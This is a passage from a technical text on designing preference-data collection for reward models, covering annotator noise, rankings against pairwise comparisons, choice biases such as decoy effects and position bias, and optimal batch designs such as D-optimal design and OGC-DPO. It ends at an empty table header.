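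In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The constant and logistic models both assume that errors depend only on the utilities of the options, so neither would predict that less consistent annotators give lower harm ratings. Averaging over more raters wouldn't remove this bias.

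Part of the link may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing "inconsistent" annotators would also remove people who sincerely see less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model, so a designer should test that before discarding anyone's answers.

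## How many options to show and what to ask about them

After a rater has read four responses, the designer can ask for the best one, a full ranking, or a score for each. The reading takes the same time whichever they ask for, but some kinds of answer give much more information than others.

### What an answer can carry

An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. Picking the best of k responses therefore carries at most log₂ k bits. Ranking all k carries at most log₂(k!) bits, because there are k! possible rankings. Scoring each response from 1 to 5 carries at most k × log₂ 5 bits.

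| Maximum bits per answer | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Rank them all | 1 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| Rate each from 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 20.9 |

Ratings look best here, but they partly reflect how the rater uses the scale, which can be unstable, as the repeated PRISM ratings described earlier show. A five-point scale is also coarse. Nine responses must share five scores, so at least four of the 36 pairs are tied. According to Lambert, the common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep ratings, if at all, as extra information.

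Rater noise brings the other formats below their maximum too. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, studied how well one can estimate the utilities of n items from m rankings of k items each, under the Plackett-Luce model. For any unbiased method, the worst-case squared error is at least

(n − 1)² / (m × (k − H)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

For pairs, k − H is 0.5, so by this measure one ranking of k items is worth 2(k − H) pairs. A ranking is a series of choices, first from k items, then from k − 1, and so on down to two. A choice from j items contributes 1 − 1/j, and these contributions add up to k − H. A rater who names only the best item makes just the first choice, which is worth 2(1 − 1/k) pairs.

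| Question | Worth in pairs | Worth per response read, compared with a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Best of 9 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
| Rank 4 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Rank 9 | 12.3 | 2.7 |

So asking for the best of k is always worth less than asking about two pairs, however many responses the rater reads. Similarly, Saha and Gopalan (2018) proved in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* that the number of questions needed to find a nearly best item grows in the same way with best-of-k answers as with pairs, whatever the size of k. If raters rank their top m, the proven minimum number of questions falls by a factor of m. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion about best-of-k answers when the goal is to rank all the items.

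These figures apply to responses of similar utility, where choices are noisy. Best-of-k does better when raters have strong and differing tastes. In the laptop example, the choice among A, C and D revealed the type of buyer every time.

Experiments in robot learning give some support for rankings. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that ranking three options worked as well for learning a reward function as choosing the best of five, in simulated driving and in a lunar landing game. The maximum information is similar, at 2.6 bits for the ranking and 2.3 for the choice, but the ranking requires showing only three options.

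### What the extra options cost

Ranking saves raters reading time but not much judging. Even with the most efficient sorting method, putting four responses in order can take five comparisons, and putting nine in order can take 19. This is close to the number of bits of information in the ranking, so a rater makes about one judgement per bit, much as with pairs. Choosing the best of nine takes eight comparisons, but the rater records only the winner.

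When outputs are long, raters spend most of their time reading. The guidelines for comparing research reports, described earlier, allowed 10 to 15 minutes per pair. At that rate, nine reports would take 45 to 68 minutes to read, and the rater would have to remember the first while judging the last.

Larger rankings also contain responses that are closer in utility and so harder to order. Suppose the responses in a set are spread evenly over a utility range of 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater orders two responses correctly 98% of the time. With four responses, neighbours differ by 1.33, and a rater comparing two neighbours directly orders them correctly 79% of the time. With nine responses, that falls to 62%.

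All this assumes that raters judge as carefully in a set of nine as in a pair, which is doubtful. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, keep their sets small because they think people can't give high-quality judgements on many choices. An answer's worth is proportional to the square of the rater's precision (γ in the previous section). If ranking four responses halves raters' precision, the ranking is worth 3.8/4, or about one pair, and loses its advantage. A pilot study can measure the time per question and how often raters give the same ordering when asked again, which is enough to compare formats for a particular kind of text.

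As the previous section showed, when users make errors, a larger set can be worse for the user choosing from it. Viappiani and Boutilier built sets of 2 to 20 rental flats for 30 simulated users. With logistic noise at γ = 1.5, the greedy set's expected utility of selection peaked at eight flats and then fell. This result doesn't justify showing raters eight responses, because the simulation didn't account for the effort of reading, and it measured the value of the option a user chose rather than what the designer learned from the choice.

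### From rankings back to pairs

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four continuations of a text. 5,000 such choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared two summaries at a time.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information, or about half a bit per pair, because some results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C without any new judgement. Each response also appears in eight of the pairs. The InstructGPT paper (2022) reports that when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted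 in a single pass. They therefore kept all the pairs from one ranking together as one training item. This also took less computation, because the reward model had to process each response only once. Nine responses needed nine evaluations, compared with 72 if the model processed both sides of every pair separately.

Later collections mostly went back to pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference, MultiPref and the research report dataset all compare two responses at a time. So do Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and the occasional side-by-side answers in ChatGPT that Lambert describes. This is probably because responses have become longer and take more time to read, and because the standard losses for reward models and DPO take pairs. Image generators are an exception. Midjourney shows its users several images and, according to Lambert, learns from which one they select. Images are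 quick to judge, and users would choose one anyway.

Some teams get more information from a pair by asking how much better the preferred response is. Lambert describes early work that used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Each rating can carry up to 3 bits, and the rater still reads only two responses. But the developers reduced each rating to a single bit for training, and the repeat tests described earlier suggest that raters' "slightly better" judgements can be very unstable.

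The training loss is no longer a good reason to avoid larger sets of responses. Tang and Feng's *Beyond Pairwise* gives a general method for training language models on best-of-k choices and on rankings of the top few responses, with DPO as a special case.

### How error falls with the size of the set

For some time, the proven limits on error in learning from rankings got worse as sets grew, even though rankings contain more information than pairs. Thekumparampil and colleagues' limit on squared error rises with the fourth power of the set size, k. Their experiments gave better results with larger sets, so the fault was presumably in the proofs.

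Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the first limit of this kind that improves with k. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. After T rankings of k responses each, the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at most roughly

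d / √(T × k)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Going from pairs to sets of eight therefore gives the same guarantee with a quarter of the questions. But T × k is the total number of responses that raters read, and this stays the same. The guarantee is thus of most use where the cost is per question. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than about d / (k√T), which leaves open whether a better method could reduce the reading as well. The formula of Hajek and colleagues suggests a modest saving: however large the ranking, it is worth at most four times as much per response read as a pair.

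To build each set, Lee and colleagues start with the most informative pair and add responses one at a time, stopping when another would lower the set's average uncertainty, so the set can stay small. This procedure has a guarantee on the final error, whereas the similar one suggested in an earlier section for mutual information has no guarantee.

Developers can fit the whole ranking at once, using the Plackett-Luce formula, or split it into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that both methods converge on the true reward, and that fitting the whole ranking has lower variance when there is a lot of data. But Lee and colleagues got better results from splitting, with less computation.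 Hajek and colleagues found splitting nearly optimal, even when each response appears in only one pair. Using each response only once avoids the correlation problem, but it keeps just two pairs from a ranking of four responses.

### When other options change the choice

All of these results rely on the assumption behind Luce's rule, which is that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are shown. This assumption is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), and the earlier example of a formal answer and its near-copy showed why it is doubtful.

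Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that the problem can reverse what a reward model learns. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate raters who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. One training set had 800 pairs, with one answer from each model in every pair. The other had 800 sets of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. In both, the raters picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but the one trained on sets of four was right less than half the time.

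The reversal happens because similar answers split the vote. In the sets of four, the three similar answers share 70% of the votes, or about 23% each, while the one short answer gets 30%. Luce's rule then gives the short answer the higher reward.

Sampling from a well-trained model makes this more likely. Suppose 80% of a model's responses are of the more popular kind, and the designer draws each set at random from that model. Xu and colleagues derive a formula showing that the reward model will favour the less popular kind unless the share of raters who prefer the more popular kind exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 50% for pairs, as it should be, but 60% for sets of three and 66% for sets of four.

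A full ranking would fix most of this. If 70% of raters put all three informative answers above the short one and the rest put them all below, each informative answer beats the short one in 70% of rankings. Splitting the rankings into pairs recovers this figure exactly. Fitting the Plackett-Luce formula to the whole rankings gives the right order but a figure of about 80%. This is a good argument for splitting, despite the higher variance. Splitting doesn't help when raters only pick the best of four, because each informative answer still loses to the short one more often than it wins.

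Similar options split the vote when they are equally good, but a clearly worse option can draw votes to the one it resembles. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the classic test of this effect, which Huber and colleagues devised in 1982. Some people choose between two brands, one cheaper and the other of higher quality. Others also see a third brand that is plainly inferior to the second but not to the first. Hardly anyone should want this decoy, but adding it tends to move people towards the second brand. Luce's rule can't produce this effect, because under it a new option lowers every other option's share. *Instructed to Bias* applies the test to language models and finds such biases in models trained to follow instructions, so replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem.

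There is less evidence about people who rate AI text. Xu and colleagues used simulated raters and a single prompt. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests a related question, whether annotators notice when someone secretly swaps the preference they just stated. In earlier experiments of this kind on moral and political attitudes, people noticed only 33% to 50% of the swaps, and some defended the reversed position. Asking raters to confirm a recorded choice may therefore be a weak check. A designer who plans to show more than two responses at a time can test IIA by showing A and B to half the raters and A, B and C to the other half, then comparing the odds of choosing A over B.

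### Position, length and ties

Pairs have biases of their own. If raters favour whichever response comes first, one can add a constant c to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(first) − u(second) + c)))

With c = 0.4, a rater picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If one response is better by 2, the rater picks it 92% of the time when it comes first and 83% when it comes second. The bias thus has about half as much effect when one response is clearly better. Randomising the order prevents the bias from favouring any particular response, and recording the order lets the designer estimate c.

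Length is harder to control because it is a property of the response, so the designer can't randomise it. Some raters also have good reasons to want a longer answer. To separate the effect of length from that of other qualities, the designer can choose pairs in which the longer response isn't usually the one the reward model already favours. Lambert lists length and formatting among the biases that are easier to detect and reduce during training. He also mentions prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response has too much influence on the choice. This bias seems likely to get worse with larger sets, since a rater with nine responses to read has more reason to skim.

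When two responses seem equally good, a forced choice between them is random. Adding a "tie" button raises the maximum information per comparison from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes Davidson's 1970 model, which treats "no preference" as a third option whose weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two weights, e^u(A) and e^u(B), where u is utility. If the constant of proportionality is 1, raters call a tie 33% of the time when the utilities are equal, 24% when they differ by 2, and 12% when they differ by 4. A tie is therefore evidence that the utilities are close, and developers who discard ties lose that evidence. However, raters differ in how readily they use the button, as the earlier study of five judges suggests, so the constant should vary by rater.

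### Questions that raters can answer easily

When raters clearly prefer one response, position bias affects them less and their answers are more repeatable. As the discussion of mutual information showed, the best questions are easy for the rater to answer but hard for the designer to predict. An example is a choice between a short answer and a long one when the designer doesn't know which the rater prefers.

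Such questions run out as the designer learns a rater's rough preferences, leaving only the exact size of each gap to measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information an answer gives about a gap is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater picks the better response. It is 0.25 when the responses are equally good, 0.105 when they differ by 2, and 0.018 when they differ by 4. Late in a collection, the useful pairs are therefore responses that differ in content but are about equally good. Each pair needs several answers, and the designer has to decide whether such fine distinctions are worth collecting that many.

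## Choosing a whole batch of comparisons

The scores described so far apply to one comparison at a time, but designers usually send raters hundreds of comparisons together and see the answers only afterwards. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the normal case, because waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair is impractical. Sending out the 300 candidate pairs with the highest scores can make a batch repetitive, because similar pairs get similar scores. For example, if a reward model's estimate of how much raters like bullet points is uncertain, pairs in which only one response has them could fill the whole batch.

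In the earlier example of short and long answers, the designer is 30% confident that the rater likes brevity. Two such questions in the same batch score 0.236 bits each, but because they overlap, the second adds only 0.162 bits on average to the first. Together they are worth 0.398 bits, less than the 0.472 bits their separate scores add up to.

In principle, the designer could score the batch as a whole. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, point out that adding questions to a batch has diminishing returns in mutual information when the designer chooses them all before seeing any answers. (Adding options to a single question is different, as an earlier section showed.) Greedy selection would therefore get at least 63% of the information in the best batch. But 300 comparisons have 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, so designers need a way to measure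 overlap that takes less computation.

### Coverage as a determinant

Suppose that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and warmth, and the designer wants to learn the weights. A vector g can then describe each comparison: the features of one response minus those of the other. A pair with g = (1, 0) differs by one unit of length and has equal warmth. The *coverage* of a batch is the logarithm of the determinant of

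V = I + Σ g gᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the comparisons in the batch. The product g gᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢ × gⱼ.

If raters reported the difference in reward directly, with constant noise, V⁻¹ would be the covariance matrix of the designer's belief about the weights. The plausible weights would form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det V), so more coverage would mean less joint uncertainty. The designer's prediction for the pair g would have variance gᵀV⁻¹g.

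To find how much a new comparison adds, factor the determinant:

det(V + g gᵀ) = det V × det(I + V⁻¹g gᵀ)

The last matrix leaves every vector perpendicular to g unchanged and stretches the vector V⁻¹g by a factor of 1 + gᵀV⁻¹g. A determinant is the product of these stretching factors, so this one equals 1 + gᵀV⁻¹g. Taking logarithms gives

gain in coverage = log(1 + gᵀV⁻¹g)

At each step, then, greedy selection adds the comparison whose outcome is hardest to predict from the rest of the batch.

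The gain has diminishing returns. When another comparison a joins the batch, gᵀV⁻¹g falls by

(gᵀV⁻¹a)² / (1 + aᵀV⁻¹a)

This is never negative, so each addition either lowers the gain from g or leaves it unchanged. The reduction is large when a and g point in similar directions. Gains are also never negative, so coverage is monotone and submodular. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in coverage.

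Suppose a designer has three candidate pairs of responses and can show raters only two. The responses in the first pair differ by one unit of length, the second pair is a duplicate of the first, and the responses in the third differ by 0.8 units of warmth.

| Comparison | Gain at the start | Gain after the first pick |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.693 | already chosen |
| Duplicate (1, 0) | 0.693 | 0.405 |
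| (0, 0.8) | 0.495 | 0.495 |

At the start V = I, so each length pair would gain log(1 + 1) and the warmth pair log(1 + 0.64). Greedy selection picks a length pair first, which changes V's diagonal to 2 and 1. The duplicate's gain falls to log(1 + ½), while the warmth pair's gain stays the same because nothing in the batch concerns warmth. Greedy selection therefore picks the warmth pair second, for a total of 1.188. Choosing the two pairs with the highest starting scores would select both duplicates, for a total of 1.099.

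The rule can choose the same pair twice. If the third pair had been (0, 0.7), its gain would have been 0.399, slightly less than the duplicate's, and the rule would have chosen the duplicate. This is reasonable because raters make mistakes, so a second answer to the same question still adds information.

Coverage also depends on the features and their units. If the designer recorded warmth on a scale ten times finer, the warmth pair would become (0, 8) and come first. Coverage also doesn't account for how good the responses are. Scheid and colleagues give the example of two excellent responses that lie close together in feature space. Comparing them reveals little about the weights, and comparing one of them with a worse but very different response reveals more.

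### OGC-DPO: pairs joined to objectives

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, apply greedy coverage to language models that must satisfy several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Most methods label each chosen pair under every objective. Theirs, called OGC-DPO, buys one judgement at a time, so that a query is a pair joined to an objective: "which of these two answers is more honest?" Each round has five steps:

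1. The current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 pairs. With four objectives, there are 12,000 possible queries.
2. For each pair, the DPO formula gives q, the probability of preferring the first response that the model's own training implies. For each objective, a small estimator network predicts p, the probability that a rater would prefer it.
3. Each query gets a vector g = (q − p) × φ, where φ is the direction in which training on that pair would move the model's parameters.
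4. Greedy selection picks 300 queries by coverage, with a separate matrix V for each objective.
5. The 300 labels train both the model and the estimators.

The factor q − p comes from the DPO loss, where the update from a comparison is proportional to q minus the label (1 if the rater prefers the first response, 0 otherwise). Averaging over the unknown label gives q − p. If the model is neutral about a pair (q = 0.5) and the estimators predict 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, the factors are −0.4 and 0.1, so the helpfulness label should move the model four times as far. The direction φ would have millions of entries, so Vu and colleagues compress it to 4,096 with a random projection. They also rescale it to length 1 so that long responses don't dominate.

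There is no estimator at first, so the method collects the first round's 300 labels at random, divided equally among the objectives. It collects 1,800 labels over six rounds.

The 63% guarantee applies to coverage within each later round, and Vu and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee a better model. The rule may also be less effective at avoiding near-duplicates than one would expect. A query with a factor of 0.4 in a new direction gains log(1.16), or 0.148. An exact duplicate would still gain 0.129, so several have to accumulate before the rule favors a different direction. In practice, the choice of queries must depend largely on the factor q − p.

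That factor can give an informative query a score of zero, because the expected update is zero when the model and the estimator both predict 50%. Mutual information would give such a pair a high score if the plausible utility functions made conflicting predictions about it.

Vu and colleagues compared OGC-DPO with random selection, ActiveDPO and APO. ActiveDPO picks pairs whose training direction is new, but it uses one matrix for all objectives and omits the factor q − p. APO picks pairs by their uncertainty in a feature space. The table gives the trained models' average reward on new prompts, multiplied by 100 for the two lower datasets.

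| Dataset and model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2 objectives), Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |
| UltraFeedback (4 objectives), Qwen3.5-9B | 79.69 | 79.63 | 79.80 | 80.01 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | 78.05 | 77.97 | 78.60 | 78.70 |
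| UltraFeedback, Gemma-3-4B | 75.22 | 75.10 | 75.20 | 75.46 |
| HelpSteer (5 objectives), Qwen3.5-9B | 69.46 | 69.41 | 69.45 | 69.55 |
| HelpSteer, Llama-3.2-3B | 69.38 | 69.38 | 69.44 | 69.67 |
| HelpSteer, Gemma-3-4B | 67.86 | 67.90 | 67.92 | 67.97 |

OGC-DPO comes first in every row. Random selection beats ActiveDPO in seven rows and APO in five, so choosing comparisons carefully can give worse results than choosing them at random.

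Part of that result comes from how Vu and colleagues count labels. ActiveDPO and APO label each pair under every objective, so with five objectives their 300 labels cover 60 pairs. Random selection and OGC-DPO can spread the same 300 labels over as many as 300 pairs. If a person judged the responses, most of the work would be reading them, and judging the same pair for honesty as well as helpfulness would take little extra effort. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that counting pairs would be fairer if one annotation supplied all the labels.

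The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results, with no human judgments. As a partial check, GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before training. OGC-DPO had the highest win rate in six of the nine settings. In one of those six, Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, its win rate was 76.4%, compared with 66.5% for random selection.

The labels also explain why the leads are so small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Vu and colleagues drew each label at random by the Bradley-Terry formula, using raw rewards, which are the table's figures divided by 100. Two responses that differ by 5 points on the table's scale differ by 0.05 in raw reward, so the simulated rater picks the better one just 51% of the time. With labels so close to coin flips, no way of choosing questions could have helped much. PKU-SafeRLHF used different reward models, whose scores often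 differ by several whole units, and the gaps between methods are wider there. (The reported error margins come from three evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if one repeated the training.)

The experiments on conflicting objectives are more persuasive. For example, in response to a request for help with a phishing website, a refusal that suggested a legitimate alternative scored 16.9 higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal but 6.2 lower on harmlessness. Some methods discard pairs with conflicting scores as noise. When Vu and colleagues excluded them from OGC-DPO, the average reward fell in all nine settings.

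The score favours these pairs without any special rule. If one estimator predicts 0.8 and another 0.3, the model can't match both, so at least one factor is 0.25 or more whatever the value of q. Conflicting pairs made up 29% to 80% of the pairs OGC-DPO chose, depending on the dataset and the round. The other ablation, which trained the estimators without the random first round, also did worse. Neither ablation removed the coverage term, so its contribution is unknown.

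### Dividing a budget before the first answer

Greedy selection builds a batch one comparison at a time. *D-optimal design* (D for determinant) instead gives each candidate a share π of the whole budget, choosing the shares that maximise the log-determinant of

V = Σ π g gᵀ

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same shares also minimise the largest value of gᵀV⁻¹g over all candidates, and that the minimum is d, the number of features. After n answers divided this way, the least certain prediction in the pool therefore has a variance of d/n (in units of the noise variance). A designer can also use the theorem to check whether a division of the budget is optimal, because no other division is better if the largest gᵀV⁻¹g is d.

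In the example with two length pairs and one warmth pair, d is 2. The best design uses half the comparisons on length, split in any way between the two identical pairs, and half on warmth. V then has 0.5 and 0.32 on its diagonal, and gᵀV⁻¹g is 2 for every pair, as the theorem requires. Random selection would use two thirds of the comparisons on length. This would raise gᵀV⁻¹g for the warmth pair to 3, so the designer would need 50% more answers to predict that pair equally well.

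The loss from random selection can be much larger when few questions give information about an important feature. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues describe a pool of L questions in which only one gives any information about a certain feature. Random selection picks that question once in every L draws on average, so the bound on its error grows in proportion to L. With an optimal design, the error bound depends on the number of features and not on the size of the pool.

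Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem from pairs to ranked lists. A list of five answers contributes the sum of g gᵀ over its ten pairwise differences to V. The designer must include or exclude whole lists, but the equivalence still holds: the shares that give the largest log-determinant also minimise the worst total uncertainty for any list. However many lists are available, some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different ones, which is 666 for 36 features.

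In a test on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of AI answers, with five answers per question, the method predicted the order of answers as well with 150 rankings as its closest rival, APO, did with 500. On 2,000 pairs from an Anthropic dataset, it needed 300 comparisons to match the rivals' results with 1,000.

These savings are probably near the maximum, because the simulated raters satisfied the method's assumptions exactly, which real raters don't. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of 100 features (36 for the Anthropic data) to the recorded preferences, then used that sum to generate the simulated answers.

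Scheid and colleagues apply the same theorem to pairs. They compute the shares, multiply them by the label budget, and round up, so some pairs may go to several raters. They bound the largest reward lost on any prompt by picking the response that the learned model scores highest. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

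### Searching among trillions of sets

Mukherjee and colleagues start with fixed lists of options. A designer who also chooses which k options to show must assign a share of the budget to every possible set of k, and there are too many sets to do this. With 100 candidates and ten options per question, there are about 17 trillion possible sets.

Thekumparampil and colleagues handle this with the Frank-Wolfe method, which improves a design in small steps. Each step calculates how fast the log-determinant would increase if each set received slightly more of the budget, then moves some of the budget to the set with the fastest increase. A set's rate of increase is the sum of gᵀV⁻¹g over its pairs. A set of ten has 45 pairs, but the whole pool of 100 has only 4,950, so a computer can calculate gᵀV⁻¹g once for each pair at every step, then add up the values for the pairs in each set.

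Checking 17 trillion sums at every step was still infeasible, so the randomised version draws 100,000 random sets and moves budget to the best one. Each step adds at most one new set, so the final design stays short enough to use.

Thekumparampil and colleagues proved that this method still reaches the best design, but the number of steps needed to guarantee this grows with the number of sets divided by the number drawn. Here that ratio is about 170 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the draw includes the single best set, but the best of 100,000 random sets is usually a decent choice. They saw no such slowdown in their experiments. For sets of three from 100 candidates, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and about 100 steps were usually enough.

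They also tested the designs on real rankings of 100 search results for a query. For every set size they tried, the designed questions led to a more accurate ranking than random ones. People agree more easily on relevance to a search than on the quality of a long answer, so this is weak evidence about preference data. But the method can still be applied to it, and sampling at each step would also make the 26 million pairs in Melikidze and colleagues' collection manageable.

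### Information that depends on the answer

Everything so far treats an answer as a measurement with constant noise, so coverage depends only on the features and the designer can calculate it in advance. Choices between responses don't work like that. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's information depends on p(1 − p), as the previous section showed, so a comparison contributes

p(1 − p) × g gᵀ

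to the information about the weights. The designer doesn't know p, the probability that the rater picks the first response, because it depends on the weights that the comparison is supposed to reveal.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the unknown factor with a lower bound. They assume that the weight vector and each response's feature vector have length at most 1, so rewards differ by at most 2. For pairs, p(1 − p) then lies between 0.105 and 0.25, and ignoring it can misstate a pair's information by at most a factor of 2.4. Reward models often give larger differences. At a difference of 4, p(1 − p) is 0.018, and ignoring it would overrate the pair by a factor of 14 compared with an evenly matched one.

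Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, instead estimate p with the current reward model. They take the features from the network's last layer before the final score, where the reward is in fact a weighted sum of the features. Their method favours pairs that are far apart in features but not too far apart in predicted reward. They compare a pair with very different predicted rewards to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which you learn little about either player.

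We can calculate when a comparison becomes too lopsided in a simple case. Suppose two responses differ in a single feature, and let z be the resulting difference in reward. Moving the responses further apart increases g gᵀ in proportion to z², but it also pushes p towards 1. The product z²p(1 − p) is largest when z(2p − 1) = 2, which gives z = 2.4 and p = 0.92. So the best pair is one where the rater has about a 92% chance of choosing the response with the higher reward. Evenly matched responses are better only when their features can differ by just as much.

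Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs, using responses from three language models to prompts from two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models again supplied the labels. Two versions of D-optimal design with the estimated p produced the best reward models overall and the most stable results. The other methods included choosing pairs at random, choosing the pairs with the least predictable answers, choosing the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, and choosing for coverage without the factor p(1 − p).

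Mukherjee and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit for pairs from adapting the design to estimated weights. This is probably because their rewards were bounded, which kept p(1 − p) within a narrow range and left little variation to correct for. Shen and colleagues' result seems more applicable to a real reward model.

Their method scores each pair once, by its contribution when V includes the entire pool, and takes the highest-scoring pairs instead of building the batch greedily. In the example with V starting from I, the two length pairs would score 0.33 each and the warmth pair 0.39. This scoring penalises directions that are common in the pool, but the scores don't change as the batch fills up, so a greedy pass is safer when the pool has many near-copies.

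An estimate of p is only as good as the reward model that produces it, and there may be no reward model before the first batch. A designer can choose the first batch by coverage alone and add the factor in later batches. Batches should also be small where contracts allow it. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125 to 1,000 and found that D-optimal design did better with smaller ones, since each new batch could use better estimates. Retraining their reward model on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

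### Asking questions in sequence

With a batch size of one, the designer sees each answer before choosing the next question. This never hurts a designer who plans perfectly, but it makes the greedy guarantee harder to obtain. Within a batch, a question's gain only has to shrink on average as other questions are added. When answers arrive between questions, the gain has to shrink after every possible answer. Golovin and Krause call this stronger property *adaptive submodularity*. Myers and colleagues explain that a score with this property keeps the 63% guarantee, now measured against the best plan that reacts to answers.

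Mutual information loses the property once the designer sees an answer. The first question about short and long answers was worth 0.236 bits. If the rater picks the long answer, as the designer expected, a second such question is worth 0.102 bits. But if the rater picks the short one, the designer becomes less certain, and the second question is worth 0.260 bits, more than the first. The batch guarantee still holds because the second question is worth 0.162 bits on average.

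In this example the failure does no harm. But Myers and colleagues cite constructed cases in which greedy questioning by mutual information does far worse than the best plan, with no fixed percentage limiting the loss. A question that reveals little may still be the right one to start with, because the designer can use its answer to choose the next question, and a rule that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that benefit.

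Volume removal does have adaptive submodularity, because it doesn't rescale probabilities after each answer, so there is always less left to remove. It is still the worse choice, because the guarantee covers only the volume removed, and two nearly identical responses remove as much as any pair can. In a simulation by Myers and colleagues, five types of user ranked six options at a time, and mutual information learned their preferences far better than volume removal did.

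As an earlier section explained, EVOI lacks diminishing returns even within a batch, because it can take several answers to change a decision. For the designer who is 10% confident that the rater likes brevity, one question is worth nothing, but two together are worth 0.04. After the rater chooses the short answer once, the next question is worth 0.15.

Krause and Guestrin give an efficient method for finding the best observations exactly when the variables form a chain, such as one sensor's readings over time. Beliefs about what raters like are rarely that simple. For variables that form a tree, Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing the best k observations for a decision is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP.

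### Where greedy questioning is the best plan

The greedy rule is to always ask the question with the highest mutual information. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) calls this entropy pursuit and proves that it removes as much uncertainty as any plan can, for any number of questions, under two conditions. The rater's errors must not depend on how close the options are, as in the constant noise model, and the designer must always be able to construct the ideal question.

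With such errors, an answer gives information about the weights only by indicating which option the rater truly prefers. The information from a question then depends only on the error rates and the predicted split between the options, and it can't exceed a fixed maximum, C. K questions can therefore provide at most K × C bits, in any order. If a question with the ideal split is always available, whatever was asked before, entropy pursuit gains C bits from each question and reaches this limit.

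When a rater compares pairs and errs one time in five, the ideal split is 50/50 and C is the 0.278 bits mentioned earlier, so ten questions give at most 2.78 bits. Small departures from the ideal split lose little information. A 45/55 split still gives 0.275 bits, and the 30/70 split in the example of short and long answers gives 0.236. Pallone and colleagues prove in general that the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal split.

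A designer with thirty written responses can't construct new ones, but one of the 435 possible pairs may well split the belief almost evenly, at least early on. The condition on errors is the bigger problem, because it would make two nearly identical responses an ideal comparison whenever they split the belief evenly. It is better to keep the logistic model and give up the proof of optimality.

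## Selecting responses for language model training, step by step

The scores and batch designs described so far assume that the designer has a pool of responses, a measure of how alike they are, and a belief about their utilities. A language model developer has to produce all three and renew them as labels come in. The work forms a loop:

| Step | Main choices | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
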